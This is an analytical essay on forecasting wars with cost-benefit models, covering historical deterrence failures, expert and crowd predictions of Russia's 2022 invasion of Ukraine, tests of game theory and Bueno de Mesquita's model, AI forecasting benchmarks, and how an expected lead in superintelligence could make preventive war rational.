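A forecaster weighing costs and benefits in late 1941 would have doubted that Japan would attack the United States. The American economy was several times larger, and much of Japan's army was already committed in China. In July and August the United States had tried to moderate Japanese policy by freezing Japan's assets and cutting off American oil, which made up most of Japan's supply.

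Japanese leaders knew they were the weaker side and, as Jervis stresses, expected an attack on Pearl Harbor to bring war with the United States. But many thought the Americans had too little at stake for an all-out effort. They expected a limited war, followed by a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. They also believed the embargo would cripple their war in China and the military balance would never again be as favorable. The attack on 7 December enraged the American public, and the war ended in 1945 with Japan's cities in ruins and the country under occupation.

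Japan estimated q correctly but was disastrously wrong about C. To deter it, the United States would have had to convince its leaders that Americans would keep fighting after early defeats. Jervis suggests that Franklin Roosevelt could have tried to do this by stressing his country's habit of fighting only unlimited wars. Jervis also suspects that Japan's leaders believed in a short war partly because the belief spared them from giving up their aims. He quotes the political scientist Robert Scalapino's judgement that they "shunted aside" the question of whether they could win.

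But the embargo had also lowered S, perhaps far enough to make a poor gamble worth taking even for unbiased leaders. Historians cannot be sure whether Japan would have attacked if its leaders had realistically judged the losses war would bring. A forecaster in August 1941 did not need to know, because the embargo made an attack more likely either way.

### The American advance in Korea, 1950

By the end of September 1950, American-led forces had driven the North Korean army out of South Korea, and Washington had to decide whether to cross the 38th parallel and conquer the North. This time the United States was the challenger, and China was trying to deter it. Communist China was a year old, poor and without nuclear weapons. A forecaster weighing costs and benefits would probably have concluded that China would not fight the United States, so the advance was fairly safe.

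American leaders had no plans to threaten China and, according to Jervis, assumed this was clear to everyone. On 3 October 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told India's ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. Officials in Washington distrusted the ambassador and treated the message as a bluff. American troops crossed within days, and on 15 October their commander, Douglas MacArthur, told President Truman that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention. China sent several hundred thousand soldiers, who drove MacArthur's army out of the North and took Seoul in January 1951. The war lasted until 1953 and ended with the front line near the 38th parallel, where it had begun.

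The Americans underestimated the likelihood of Chinese intervention because they misread how China viewed staying out. Chinese leaders considered it intolerable because it would have left a hostile army on their border. Fearon's selection effect cannot explain this failure, because MacArthur's assurance is good evidence that the Americans had not allowed for Chinese intervention.

The bias responsible is harder to identify. Officials already believed China was cautious and interpreted the warning to fit that belief, but Jervis also reports Lebow's finding that they were preoccupied with the downsides of stopping.

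### Egypt crosses the canal, 1973

Israeli military intelligence relied on a cost-benefit forecast in 1973. Its analysts held that Egypt would not start a war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel, because it would lose without them. Egypt did not yet have enough of either, so the analysts discounted its preparations until almost the last moment.

Egyptian leaders largely agreed with them about the military balance. They considered their own forces inferior and expected a powerful Israeli response and heavy casualties. But President Anwar Sadat thought Israel would only grow stronger, and that the humiliation of 1967 was becoming unbearable at home. He replaced commanders until he found some who thought they could work around Israel's advantages in aircraft and tanks. They planned to seize a strip of land across the Suez Canal and hoped that outside powers would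 impose a ceasefire before Israel could retake it.

Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal on 6 October 1973 and held their ground for more than a week. Israeli troops then crossed in the other direction and cut off an Egyptian army before a ceasefire took hold. The war nevertheless opened the way to negotiations, and Israel returned Sinai under the peace treaty of 1979.

The forecasters set S too high and measured π against the wrong goal, since Egypt needed only to break the stalemate, not to defeat Israel. Egypt's leaders also made mistakes, such as expecting Israel to tolerate the loss of its canal positions, but their decision fits the basic model once S is low enough. Some wars can begin without any misperception by the attacker.

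Lebow and Stein would object that the decision did not follow the process that deterrence theorists describe. Stein examined five occasions between 1969 and 1973 when Egypt considered using force, and found that its leaders were absorbed in their own needs and gave little thought to Israel's. Forecasters can draw much the same lesson from both readings, which is to look harder at what the challenger thinks it will lose by waiting.

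### The near-accidents of the Cuban missile crisis, 1962

In September 1962 American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because the risk was out of keeping with its past behaviour. They were wrong. When the missiles turned up in October, a cost-benefit forecaster would have correctly predicted that neither John F. Kennedy nor Nikita Khrushchev would choose nuclear war, but that forecast would have left out much of the danger.

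American leaders thought it obvious that the United States would not tolerate Soviet missiles in Cuba. Jervis argues that they were right that Soviet leaders disliked high risks, but did not see that deploying the missiles looked fairly safe from Moscow. In late 1961 American officials had publicised their nuclear superiority to restrain Khrushchev, but this made the status quo look worse to the Soviet Union. Soviet participants at a 1987 conference said that some in Moscow had feared an American first strike, and that the missiles were meant partly to protect Cuba and partly to correct the nuclear imbalance.

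By 27 October both leaders were looking for a way to end the crisis, but they did not fully control their forces. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. Another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory, and the political scientist Scott Sagan found that the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear-armed missiles. American ships dropped small signalling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to using the torpedo. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

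No change to q, π, C or S would have accounted for these incidents. They are better evidence than July 1914 for Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. Jervis thinks the US Navy's unauthorised harassment of Soviet submarines probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue. That result was lucky, and we cannot tell from one crisis how often similar incidents would end as well.

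### The case for calling leaders rational

The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato reject much of the psychological account. In *How States Think* (2023), they argue that most states are rational most of the time, even if they do not always succeed. Under their test, as Gluck (2023) describes it in *What Makes a State Rational?*, leaders must act on a credible theory of international politics, one with realistic assumptions, consistent logic and supporting evidence. The government must also decide through uninhibited debate, without lying, coercion or withholding information, although one person may make the final decision. Leaders need not calculate probabilities, which Mearsheimer and Rosato think is impossible in international politics.

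They apply this test to ten decisions that others have called irrational, including Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and find all ten rational. They also give four examples of irrational decisions, which they regard as exceptions.

They are right to insist on judging the process and not the result. A careful decision can end badly, and scholars who know the ending can easily find bias in whatever came before it. In *Essence of Decision Making* (2023), an exchange with the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, they also complained that her critical review of the book never defined rationality. Anyone who calls a decision irrational does need a standard that does not depend on the outcome.

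The test is of limited use to a forecaster because so many decisions pass it. Realist, liberal and constructivist theories can all count as credible, and they often support different policies. The Mises Institute's reviewer calls this a low bar, since the book counts the case for expanding NATO as credible even though Mearsheimer was a leading critic of the policy. In 1941 a realist could have advised Japan either to fight before its power declined or to give way to a stronger opponent. A forecaster could not have predicted which Tokyo would choose just by knowing that it was rational in this sense.

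The test does exclude some theories, but not always helpfully. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Realism meets reality*, the book lists the theory of audience costs as not credible. By that standard, a leader who held back because he expected voters to punish a failed bluff might count as irrational, although Fearon's account of deterrence relies on leaders reasoning this way.

Gluck also finds the case studies too short to show that real debate took place. Mearsheimer and Rosato say French leaders deliberated after Munich but do not describe how, so the prime minister could have strong-armed his opponents. They note that Lyndon Johnson met his advisers before escalating in Vietnam, but say little about what was discussed. They also call Russia's invasion of Ukraine rational despite reports that officials kept bad news from Vladimir Putin. On probabilities, Gluck points out that the United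 States sensibly spends more on stopping terrorists than on preparing for a British landing in Massachusetts. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer adds in *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024) that Mearsheimer and Rosato mistake psychologists' revisions of particular assumptions for a rejection of rationality in general.

If leaders regularly underestimate the cost of war when they find the status quo intolerable, a forecaster can allow for the error. Irrationality could therefore be the norm without making states unpredictable, contrary to a warning by Mearsheimer and Rosato that the Independent Institute's review quotes. Purely random errors would be harder to forecast, but the errors psychologists describe are not purely random.

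### Evidence that does not start from failure

Most cases in the misperception literature are failures of deterrence. Lebow and Stein chose failures because they are easy to identify and leave better records, but the same biases may have been present when deterrence worked.

Looking only at wars also leaves out misperceptions that kept leaders from fighting. In the 1930s British officials overestimated the damage from each ton of German bombs by a factor of 25, and wrongly believed that Hitler had built his air force to destroy cities. Jervis calls this self-deterrence, because the British frightened themselves far more than German policy could explain. In the model, they set C much too high. A forecaster who has read only about 1914 and 1941 will expect misperception to make war more likely, but it can also delay or prevent war.

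Experimenters can avoid this selection problem by choosing the situation before anyone knows the result. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues ran three large experiments on biases that tend to favour confrontation: taking risks to avoid a loss, assuming that harm was deliberate, and marking down a proposal because the other side made it. Groups were just as biased as individuals, although many scholars had expected discussion to dilute such biases. This held whether groups had a leader or decided as equals, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022), Kertzer added that groups sometimes took even more risk than individuals when facing a loss. Forecasters should therefore not assume that a cabinet or politburo will correct its leader's errors.

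Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the gap between the two groups. This weakens the usual objection that ordinary volunteers are not heads of government. In a separate experiment with members of Israel's parliament, he and two colleagues found that costly signals raised estimates of a rival's resolve. The size of the increase depended on the member's general outlook on foreign policy, not on military or political experience. The same warning may therefore deter one leader but not another, even if both have the same information.

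Kertzer, Carly Wayne and two other colleagues found in 2025 that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, but revised them less when new information arrived. If governments behave the same way, a defender's reputation before a crisis will affect q more than any signal it sends during the crisis.

Archival evidence suggests that advisers influence these decisions. Kertzer and three other researchers studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Conflictual decisions became more likely as hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers controlled for the president's own views. The sample was not limited to disasters, but presidents choose their advisers and may pick hawks when they already expect a fight. Even so, outsiders can often observe who is advising a leader before a decision is made,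 but not the leader's estimates of q and C.

These studies show that the biases exist and in which direction they skew judgment, but not how often they determine whether states go to war, because volunteers in an experiment don't face the consequences of a war and researchers can't run repeated experiments on a government. The results do cast doubt on one popular remedy, seeing the dispute through the rival's eyes. When Kertzer and two colleagues asked people in China and the United States to do this in 2024, it often made them favour escalation instead of cooperation.

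## How forecasts based on costs and benefits have fared

When Russia massed troops around Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22, most analysts who publicly predicted whether it would attack said it would not. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, reviewed what prominent scholars, think-tank analysts and regional specialists wrote between late 2021 and the invasion on 24 February 2022. A great many of those who thought a full invasion unlikely, possibly the large majority, argued that it would do Russia too much harm.

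### Right about the cost, wrong about the decision

These forecasts followed the basic model's reasoning. Frederick Kagan and colleagues at the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, reviewed the risks Vladimir Putin should expect and judged him "very unlikely to launch an invasion". The head of Ukrainian research at the Russian Academy of Sciences warned of "another Afghanistan". Most writers stressed sanctions, and several added that casualties and economic damage would erode the support that kept Putin in power.

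Russia did suffer enormous losses of life, money and reputation by invading Ukraine, and it had good warning that it would. Sanctions imposed after it seized Crimea in 2014 had cost it an estimated 2.5 to 3 per cent of GDP a year, and Ukraine had since invested heavily in its army. The forecasters estimated the cost of war (C) about right, but they wrongly assumed that Putin had done so too and would weigh it as they did.

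Driedger and Polianskii attribute the decision to a growing willingness to take risks combined with misplaced certainty, the overconfidence about outcomes and risks that Jervis describes. In a separate study, Driedger found that Russia's leaders accepted more and more risk in their military operations, from Georgia in 2008 through Crimea and eastern Ukraine to the full invasion. As for misplaced certainty, Russian officials who defected have described subordinates telling the leadership what it wanted to hear. American intelligence chiefs reported that Putin doubted Europe would react forcefully in a winter of high energy prices. Moscow also left large reserves in Western institutions, which Western governments froze as soon as the fighting began. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody could have predicted such sanctions.

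In the worked example, a taste for gambles and a low estimate of the cost of war can together lead to an attack that neither would cause alone. When the chance of resistance (q) is 0.75, attacking is worth 32.5 and the status quo 40. A leader who likes gambles enough to add 5 to the value of attacking gets 37.5 and does not attack. Neither does a leader who is neutral about risk but thinks war would cost 25 instead of 30, and so values attacking at 36.25. A leader with both traits values attacking at 41.25 and attacks.

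The evidence for misplaced certainty is the stronger of the two. Moscow left its reserves exposed, which is hard to explain unless it expected milder sanctions. The study of risk acceptance came out after the invasion, and the highest level it reports is for the invasion itself. In 2021, an analyst could reasonably have read the same record as showing a cautious government that kept its operations limited and took some care to avoid a backlash. Putin's optimism about sanctions also had some basis. The 2014 measures largely spared oil and gas, Germany and Russia started the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline project in 2015, and German leaders did not publicly threaten to cancel it as the troops gathered.

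Driedger and Polianskii, who had themselves thought an invasion unlikely, do not blame cost-benefit reasoning itself, because a model can include a taste for risk, an overly optimistic view of the war or an extreme attachment to Ukraine. They argue that analysts left these factors out because they had plenty of evidence about costs but little about anything else, and people rely on whatever comes most easily to mind. The better forecasters stated their assumptions. Henry Hale, a specialist on Russian public opinion, thought war might not come, but only if "Putin understands all this". Driedger and Polianskii also accept that emotion, or a sense of what response was fitting, may have played a part that no cost-benefit model captures.

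This is a fair defence of the theory, but it helps forecasters less because they need those inputs in advance. Driedger and Polianskii did not sample the forecasts systematically or score them, so their finding that guarded, many-sided forecasts did better rests on their own reading of the texts.

### Spies and crowds

The American and British governments correctly predicted Russia's decision to invade Ukraine. By early December 2021, American intelligence held that Russia had plans to invade with 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022, according to the background note to *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), a question the RAND Forecasting Initiative put to volunteer forecasters. In January 2022, the British Foreign Office accused Moscow of planning to install a friendly leader in Kyiv. On 18 February, President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to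 attack.

French intelligence disagreed with Washington and London. Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, told *Le Monde* after the invasion that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. The think-tank analysts had reasoned the same way. Washington and London relied more on evidence of what Russia was preparing to do, which a forecaster can use without first deciding whether the plan is wise.

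The same American officials badly overestimated the Russian army and expected Kyiv to fall quickly. It was common to predict the invasion correctly but misjudge the war. The blog Astral Codex Ten graded several commentators in the first days of the fighting. Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer, and Richard Hanania, an American commentator, both predicted the invasion but expected weak Ukrainian resistance. Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, had repeatedly argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, and concluded that it would not try because "Putin is not a fool". Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity executive who had consistently warned of war, was a possible exception.

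The pattern makes sense if Putin was following the basic model with bad estimates. Observers who shared his low opinion of Ukraine's defences predicted his choice because they were unknowingly using similar estimates. Luttwak had a better estimate of how the war would go, but he forecast Putin's choice wrongly because Putin did not share that estimate.

Forecasting crowds did better than most of the experts but gave no clear warning. On Metaculus, a site where volunteers post probabilities, the chance of an invasion was 44 per cent on 31 January 2022 and 49 per cent on 2 February. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, it was 36 per cent on 14 February and barely reached 50 before the attack. Metaculus's 44 per cent gives a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.31, and Manifold's 36 per cent gives 0.41. Both are worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss. An analyst whose "very unlikely"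 meant 10 per cent would score 0.81, while Hanania's 65 per cent on 2 February scores 0.12.

Forecasters cannot be ranked on one event, because someone who always predicts war would have come out on top. Crowd forecasters were also no better than intelligence agencies at predicting the course of the fighting. On the first day of the war, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of Kyiv falling by 1 April as high as 90 per cent.

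### A high score for predicting no change

A larger set of forecasts about the same war gives a better idea of what experts get right. In *Norske eksperters prediksjoner om krigen i Ukraina*, Wicken and Beadle (2024) collected 173 predictions made between June 2021 and June 2023 by ten of the experts most cited in Norwegian media. They kept only statements that expressed a likelihood and that later events could confirm or refute. An expert scored a hit for rating the correct outcome as more likely, and half a hit for words such as "possible" that suggest roughly even odds.

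The experts were right 81 per cent of the time, but on the 25 predictions about whether Russia would invade and how the invasion would unfold, they were right 48 per cent of the time. Two of the ten experts foresaw the invasion, two called it possible, and six used words implying a chance below 40 per cent.

| Subject | Predictions | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The invasion | 25 | 48 |
| Capture of territory, counter-offensives | 12 | 79 |
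| Negotiations and the end of the war | 23 | 87 |
| Escalation, such as an attack on NATO | 48 | 95 |
| Nuclear weapons | 14 | 96 |
| Stability of the Russian government | 15 | 97 |

The high scores are on questions where the usual answer is that nothing changes. Wicken and Beadle checked this by taking the 142 predictions where "no change" was a possible answer and choosing it every time. This rule was right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who knew nothing about Russia could apply it, and it would have missed the invasion.

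Cost-benefit reasoning has the same weakness when forecasters use it carelessly. Major wars nearly always look likely to leave the attacker worse off, so an analyst who asks only whether an attack would benefit the attacker will nearly always answer no. The 96 per cent figure on nuclear weapons is therefore only weak evidence that the experts understood Russian nuclear decisions.

Missing the invasion was not a sign of a bad forecaster either. Experts who got the invasion phase wrong were right on 86 per cent of their other predictions, compared with 90 per cent for those who got it right, and the numbers are too small for that gap to mean much. Governments that dropped advisers for failing to predict the February 2022 invasion would not necessarily have improved their forecasts.

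### Game theorists against students

If cost-benefit reasoning helps people predict conflicts, game theorists should be good at predicting them. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested this with six real disputes. Green gave participants a short description of each dispute, the roles of those involved and a list of three to six possible decisions, including the one the parties actually made. He e-mailed 558 game theorists, and 21 of them supplied 99 forecasts. Other participants, mostly students, made 207 forecasts using only their own judgement. Another 933 people role-played the disputants until they reached a decision or ran out of time, which produced 158 forecasts.

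Across the six disputes, the game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time on average, the people using unaided judgement 28 per cent and the role-players 64 per cent. Picking at random from the lists would have scored 27 per cent. The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came largely from one case, which they got right 84 per cent of the time. In that case, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its own products, and no opponent was involved. When Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, removed the case, the game theorists' accuracy fell to 28 per cent, about the same as chance.

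*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green 2005) dropped that case and added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had written about forecasting. Before giving talks on the subject, Green asked 77 people how accurate they expected each group's forecasts to be. The median guess was 50 per cent for game theorists, who scored 31; 40 per cent for role-players, who scored 62; and 30 per cent for novices working alone, who scored 31.

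| Dispute | Chance | Students alone | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance sales through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
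| Iraq and Syria, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average (per cent correct) | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists with less than five years in the field made slightly better forecasts than those with more experience, and those who spent longer on the task did no better.

Game theorists had several answers. Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting the decision in a single real conflict is "not what game theory is good at", and Robert Wilson of Stanford has said that the theory shows people what to take into account but doesn't give specific answers. Two sets of commentators suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better than others, so Green chose the three new disputes with that in mind. Erev, Roth and colleagues made the broader point in a 2007 paper that an experiment can show a theory is false without showing whether it is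 still a useful approximation. Gary Bolton argued that designing a good role-play itself takes some knowledge of game theory, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog's summary of the exchange.

The game theorists may also have used little game theory. They spent an average of about 40 minutes on each dispute. Green had five economics students rate the reasoning behind each forecast from 0 to 10, and the average was 2.6 for evidence of game-theory knowledge and 2.2 for applying it. Forecasts that showed more knowledge were right 48 per cent of the time and the others 33 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Green replies that the participants knew he was testing game theory, so if they did not use it, they presumably thought it was useless here or not worth the trouble. That is a reasonable inference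 about how game theorists work in practice, but it leaves open how well a team with a month and a proper model could forecast.

The larger problem for great-power crises is that only one of the eight disputes, between Iraq and Syria, was a crisis between states. Three of the others were labour disputes, three were commercial and one was a protest by artists. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and was filling the reservoir, Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam, and both were massing troops. Saudi Arabia mediated and the two countries did not go to war. Six of the eight game theorists got this right, as did nine of the ten role-playing groups and about half of the students. It was the game theorists' best result in the table, but there were too few forecasts for the gap between them and the role-players to be evidence that role-playing works better.

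The advantage of role-playing across all eight disputes is harder to dismiss. A player facing a real opponent finds out what that opponent will refuse, while someone reading a description has to guess. Since much of the evidence comes from Green and his supporter Armstrong, a test by sceptics would be worth more than another by them. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) called for game theorists to run one.

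### Measuring power

A forecaster who applies the basic model to a war needs the challenger's chance of winning (π). Political scientists have usually based it on the capability ratio, one state's share of the two sides' combined capabilities. A state with four times its rival's capabilities has a ratio of 0.8. The standard index of capabilities combines military spending, troops, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population.

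Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes and found it "barely better than random guessing". They then used machine learning to find the best way to predict outcomes from the same data. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the ratio did. The data on steel production and troop numbers therefore contained useful information, but political scientists had lost most of it by combining the data into a ratio.

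Many published tests of deterrence use the capability ratio to account for power. Carroll and Kenkel replaced the ratio with their score in 18 earlier studies, and the fit usually improved, including on data not used to estimate the model. Some studies may have found that power matters little because they measured it badly. Carroll and Kenkel also repeated a 2008 study of how power and benefits relate to conflict. Unlike the original study, they found conflict most likely when the state that benefits least from the existing order is much stronger than its opponent. The basic model predicts this, because such a state has a high π and a low value for the status quo (S).

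The score is a limited guide to a crisis. It predicts who prevails once a dispute has begun, but governments choose which disputes to enter, so Fearon's selection effect applies. It is also an outsider's estimate, which may differ from the attacking government's own. A score that correctly rated Ukraine's chances in February 2022 would have made an invasion look less likely, and a forecast based on it would have failed as Luttwak's did.

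### Bueno de Mesquita's model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has sold forecasts from a rational-choice model to governments and companies since the early 1980s. He often advertises an accuracy of about 90 per cent, which he attributes to a CIA evaluation. The original model treats a policy as the result of bargaining among everyone with a say in it. Specialists on the country estimate each player's position on a scale from 0 to 100, its influence, and its salience, meaning how much it cares about the issue. A player's weight is its influence times its salience.

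Suppose three factions are deciding how hard their country should press a neighbour, where 0 means leaving it alone and 100 means war.

| Faction | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Economic ministries | 50 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Security services | 90 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |

The model starts from the weighted median, the position with no more than half the total weight on either side, which here is 50. It then simulates rounds of bargaining. In each round, every player works out whether it expects to gain by challenging each of the others. Players who expect to lose a confrontation move towards the challenger, and the model recalculates the median. It stops when no player expects to gain from another round.

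The model depends heavily on the specialists' numbers. If they rate the economic ministries' salience at 0.5 instead of 1.0, the starting median rises from 50 to 90, while a simple weighted average rises only from 61 to 63. A good forecast from the model is therefore partly due to the specialists' judgment.

The CIA evaluation supports the advertised figure. Stanley Feder, an agency analyst, wrote in 1995 that the model's forecasts had been accurate about 90 per cent of the time, but so had the agency's ordinary forecasts. The hit rate alone therefore doesn't show that the model improves on the usual method. The model's forecasts were more precise, however, hitting what Feder called the bull's eye twice as often, which is a real gain for a policymaker who needs to know the terms of a deal.

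Independent tests have produced less favorable results. In 2006, the political scientist Christopher Achen published a comparison of bargaining models, including one derived from Bueno de Mesquita's, on decisions by the European Union. He found that a weighted average of the players' positions predicted outcomes about as well as any of the more elaborate models. Bueno de Mesquita later reported that a new version of his model beat the others on the same data, but he ran that test himself, on decisions whose outcomes were already known.

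In *Judging Judgment* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita answers the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had questioned the evidence for his forecasting record. He writes that his peer-reviewed publications contain hundreds of forecasts made before the event, and that models of this kind have beaten both experts and rival models with few false alarms or missed events. He deserves credit for publishing forecasts in advance, which most political scientists do not do. But without an outsider to choose the questions and score the forecasts, readers cannot tell how hard the questions were, and the Norwegian results show how much difficulty matters.

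His model also seems best suited to cases where many players bargain and specialists know their positions, such as a trade dispute or a vote on export controls. Russia's decision to invade Ukraine, by contrast, depended almost entirely on Putin's view, and American and European officials have said that even some of his senior advisers did not know it.

### Experts, crowds and machines

Tetlock's study is the best-known test of political experts' forecasts. According to Wicken and Beadle's summary, he gathered 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts between the late 1980s and 2003, on questions such as whether plotters would attempt a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. The experts struggled to beat a rule that gave every possible answer the same probability. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, did better than hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything. An analyst who predicts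 every crisis from its expected costs is a hedgehog in this sense.

Tetlock also found that the experts most in demand with the media were the worst forecasters, a finding people often repeat. He has since told Beadle that a few individuals produced that correlation. It did not appear in a Norwegian tournament that Beadle ran from 2017 to 2020.

In that tournament 267 experts made about 150,000 forecasts. Their Brier scores were no better than guessing would have earned, and no better than those of the non-experts who took part. Yet they picked the right answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The most likely explanation is overconfidence, which can cancel out the benefit of being right more often. On a question with three possible answers, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors over all three, so lower is better. Someone who gives each answer a one-in-three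 chance scores 0.67. An expert who is right 52 per cent of the time, but always puts 90 per cent on the favourite and 5 on each of the others, would average 0.83. The same expert would average 0.61 by putting 52 per cent on the favourite and 24 on each of the others.

That error is easier to correct than ignorance. In a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that training, teamwork and combining many people's estimates all improved accuracy. They also found that a small group of volunteers, the superforecasters, stayed ahead year after year. Wicken and Beadle cite later work showing that participants could usefully distinguish more than six levels of probability, and the best of them more than eleven. On questions about nuclear use, escalation and a peace agreement in Ukraine, ordinary volunteers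 on the public site Good Judgment Open did at least as well as the Norwegian experts.

AI systems have been catching up with the best human forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its continuously updated test. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Extrapolating from the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants in a Metaculus tournament. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the gap reported in late 2025 may be out of date.

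These averages cover hundreds of questions, many of them about things that change every week, such as prices and polls. A system could match the superforecasters on all of them and still make the same mistake as the analysts about a leader who sees the costs differently, particularly if it was trained on what those analysts wrote about deterrence. Researchers cannot easily test for this using the invasion of Ukraine, because any current model's training data includes the outcome. They have to wait for new crises, few of which will involve great powers.

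## When an expected AI lead could make attack rational

Most of the analysts who doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine reasoned that war would leave Russia worse off. War nearly always leaves both sides worse off than a settlement with the same outcome, because neither gets back the lives and money it spends on fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained how governments that weigh everything carefully can still end up at war. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies his explanation to the period before one state builds superintelligence.

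### Why a settlement can fail

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The stronger would win a war with probability 0.8, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, whoever won. War is then worth 0.7 to the stronger state and 0.1 to the weaker one. Both would do better under any division that gives the stronger state between 0.7 and 0.9. This bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so it exists whenever fighting causes losses. Fearon argues that explaining a war between rational states requires showing what kept them from settling within this range, not just that the attacker expected to gain more than it lost.

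One obstacle is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and it has reason to hide or exaggerate them to get a better deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Russia therefore refused concessions that Japan thought it could win by force. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had told them how good its army was, and revealing its plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

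AI could make such disagreements more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments could both expect to win, with one unaware that the other had already hacked its systems. A state that demonstrated a new cyberweapon to prove its strength would also show its rival which vulnerabilities to fix.

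Fearon allows that rational states might also fight over an indivisible stake, such as which prince sits on a throne, though he thinks they can usually offer compensation. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that an indivisible stake does not explain war, because the two sides could draw lots, with the odds set at each side's chance of winning a war. In the example, the lottery would be worth 0.8 to the stronger state and 0.2 to the weaker, 0.1 more than each would expect from war. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize. If the United States and China drew lots for the right to build superintelligence first, few people would expect the loser to stop work.

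Powell treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, in which no bargain holds because one side will later be able to break it. The same problem can lead to preventive war, an attack launched because the attacker expects to be weaker later. In Fearon's account, the declining state mainly fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. While still weak, the rival would gladly promise restraint to avoid an attack, but nobody can hold it to that promise afterwards. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

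### A preventive war in two periods

Suppose the same two states divide a stake of 1 today and another stake of 1 tomorrow. If the stronger state fights today, the winner takes both stakes, so war is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.5. If it waits, it can get at most 1 today, if its rival concedes the whole stake to avoid war, and tomorrow it can get what fighting would then be worth. If AI leaves its chance of winning at 0.8, fighting tomorrow is worth 0.7, so waiting is worth at most 1.7. If the rival's AI cuts that chance to 0.1, fighting tomorrow is worth nothing, so waiting is worth at most 1, less than the 1.5 from fighting today.

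If r is the probability of the worse outcome, waiting is worth 1.7 − 0.7r, and attacking is the better choice when r is above 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29 per cent. A leader who thinks r is 20 per cent values waiting at 1.56 and holds back. Another leader of the same country, who faces the same armies and the same losses from war and disagrees only about what AI will do, thinks r is 40 per cent, values waiting at 1.42 and attacks.

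The rival would prefer a deal to war. Suppose both sides know the shift is coming, and the rival offers the stronger state all of today's stake and 0.6 of tomorrow's. The stronger state would get 1.6 instead of the 1.5 it expects from war, and the rival would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But by tomorrow the rival could win a war with probability 0.9, so war would be worth 0.8 to it and it would have no reason to settle for 0.4.

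| Change to the example | War today | Waiting, same odds | Waiting, worse odds | Attack pays if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 29% |
| Rival concedes only 0.9 today | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 14% |
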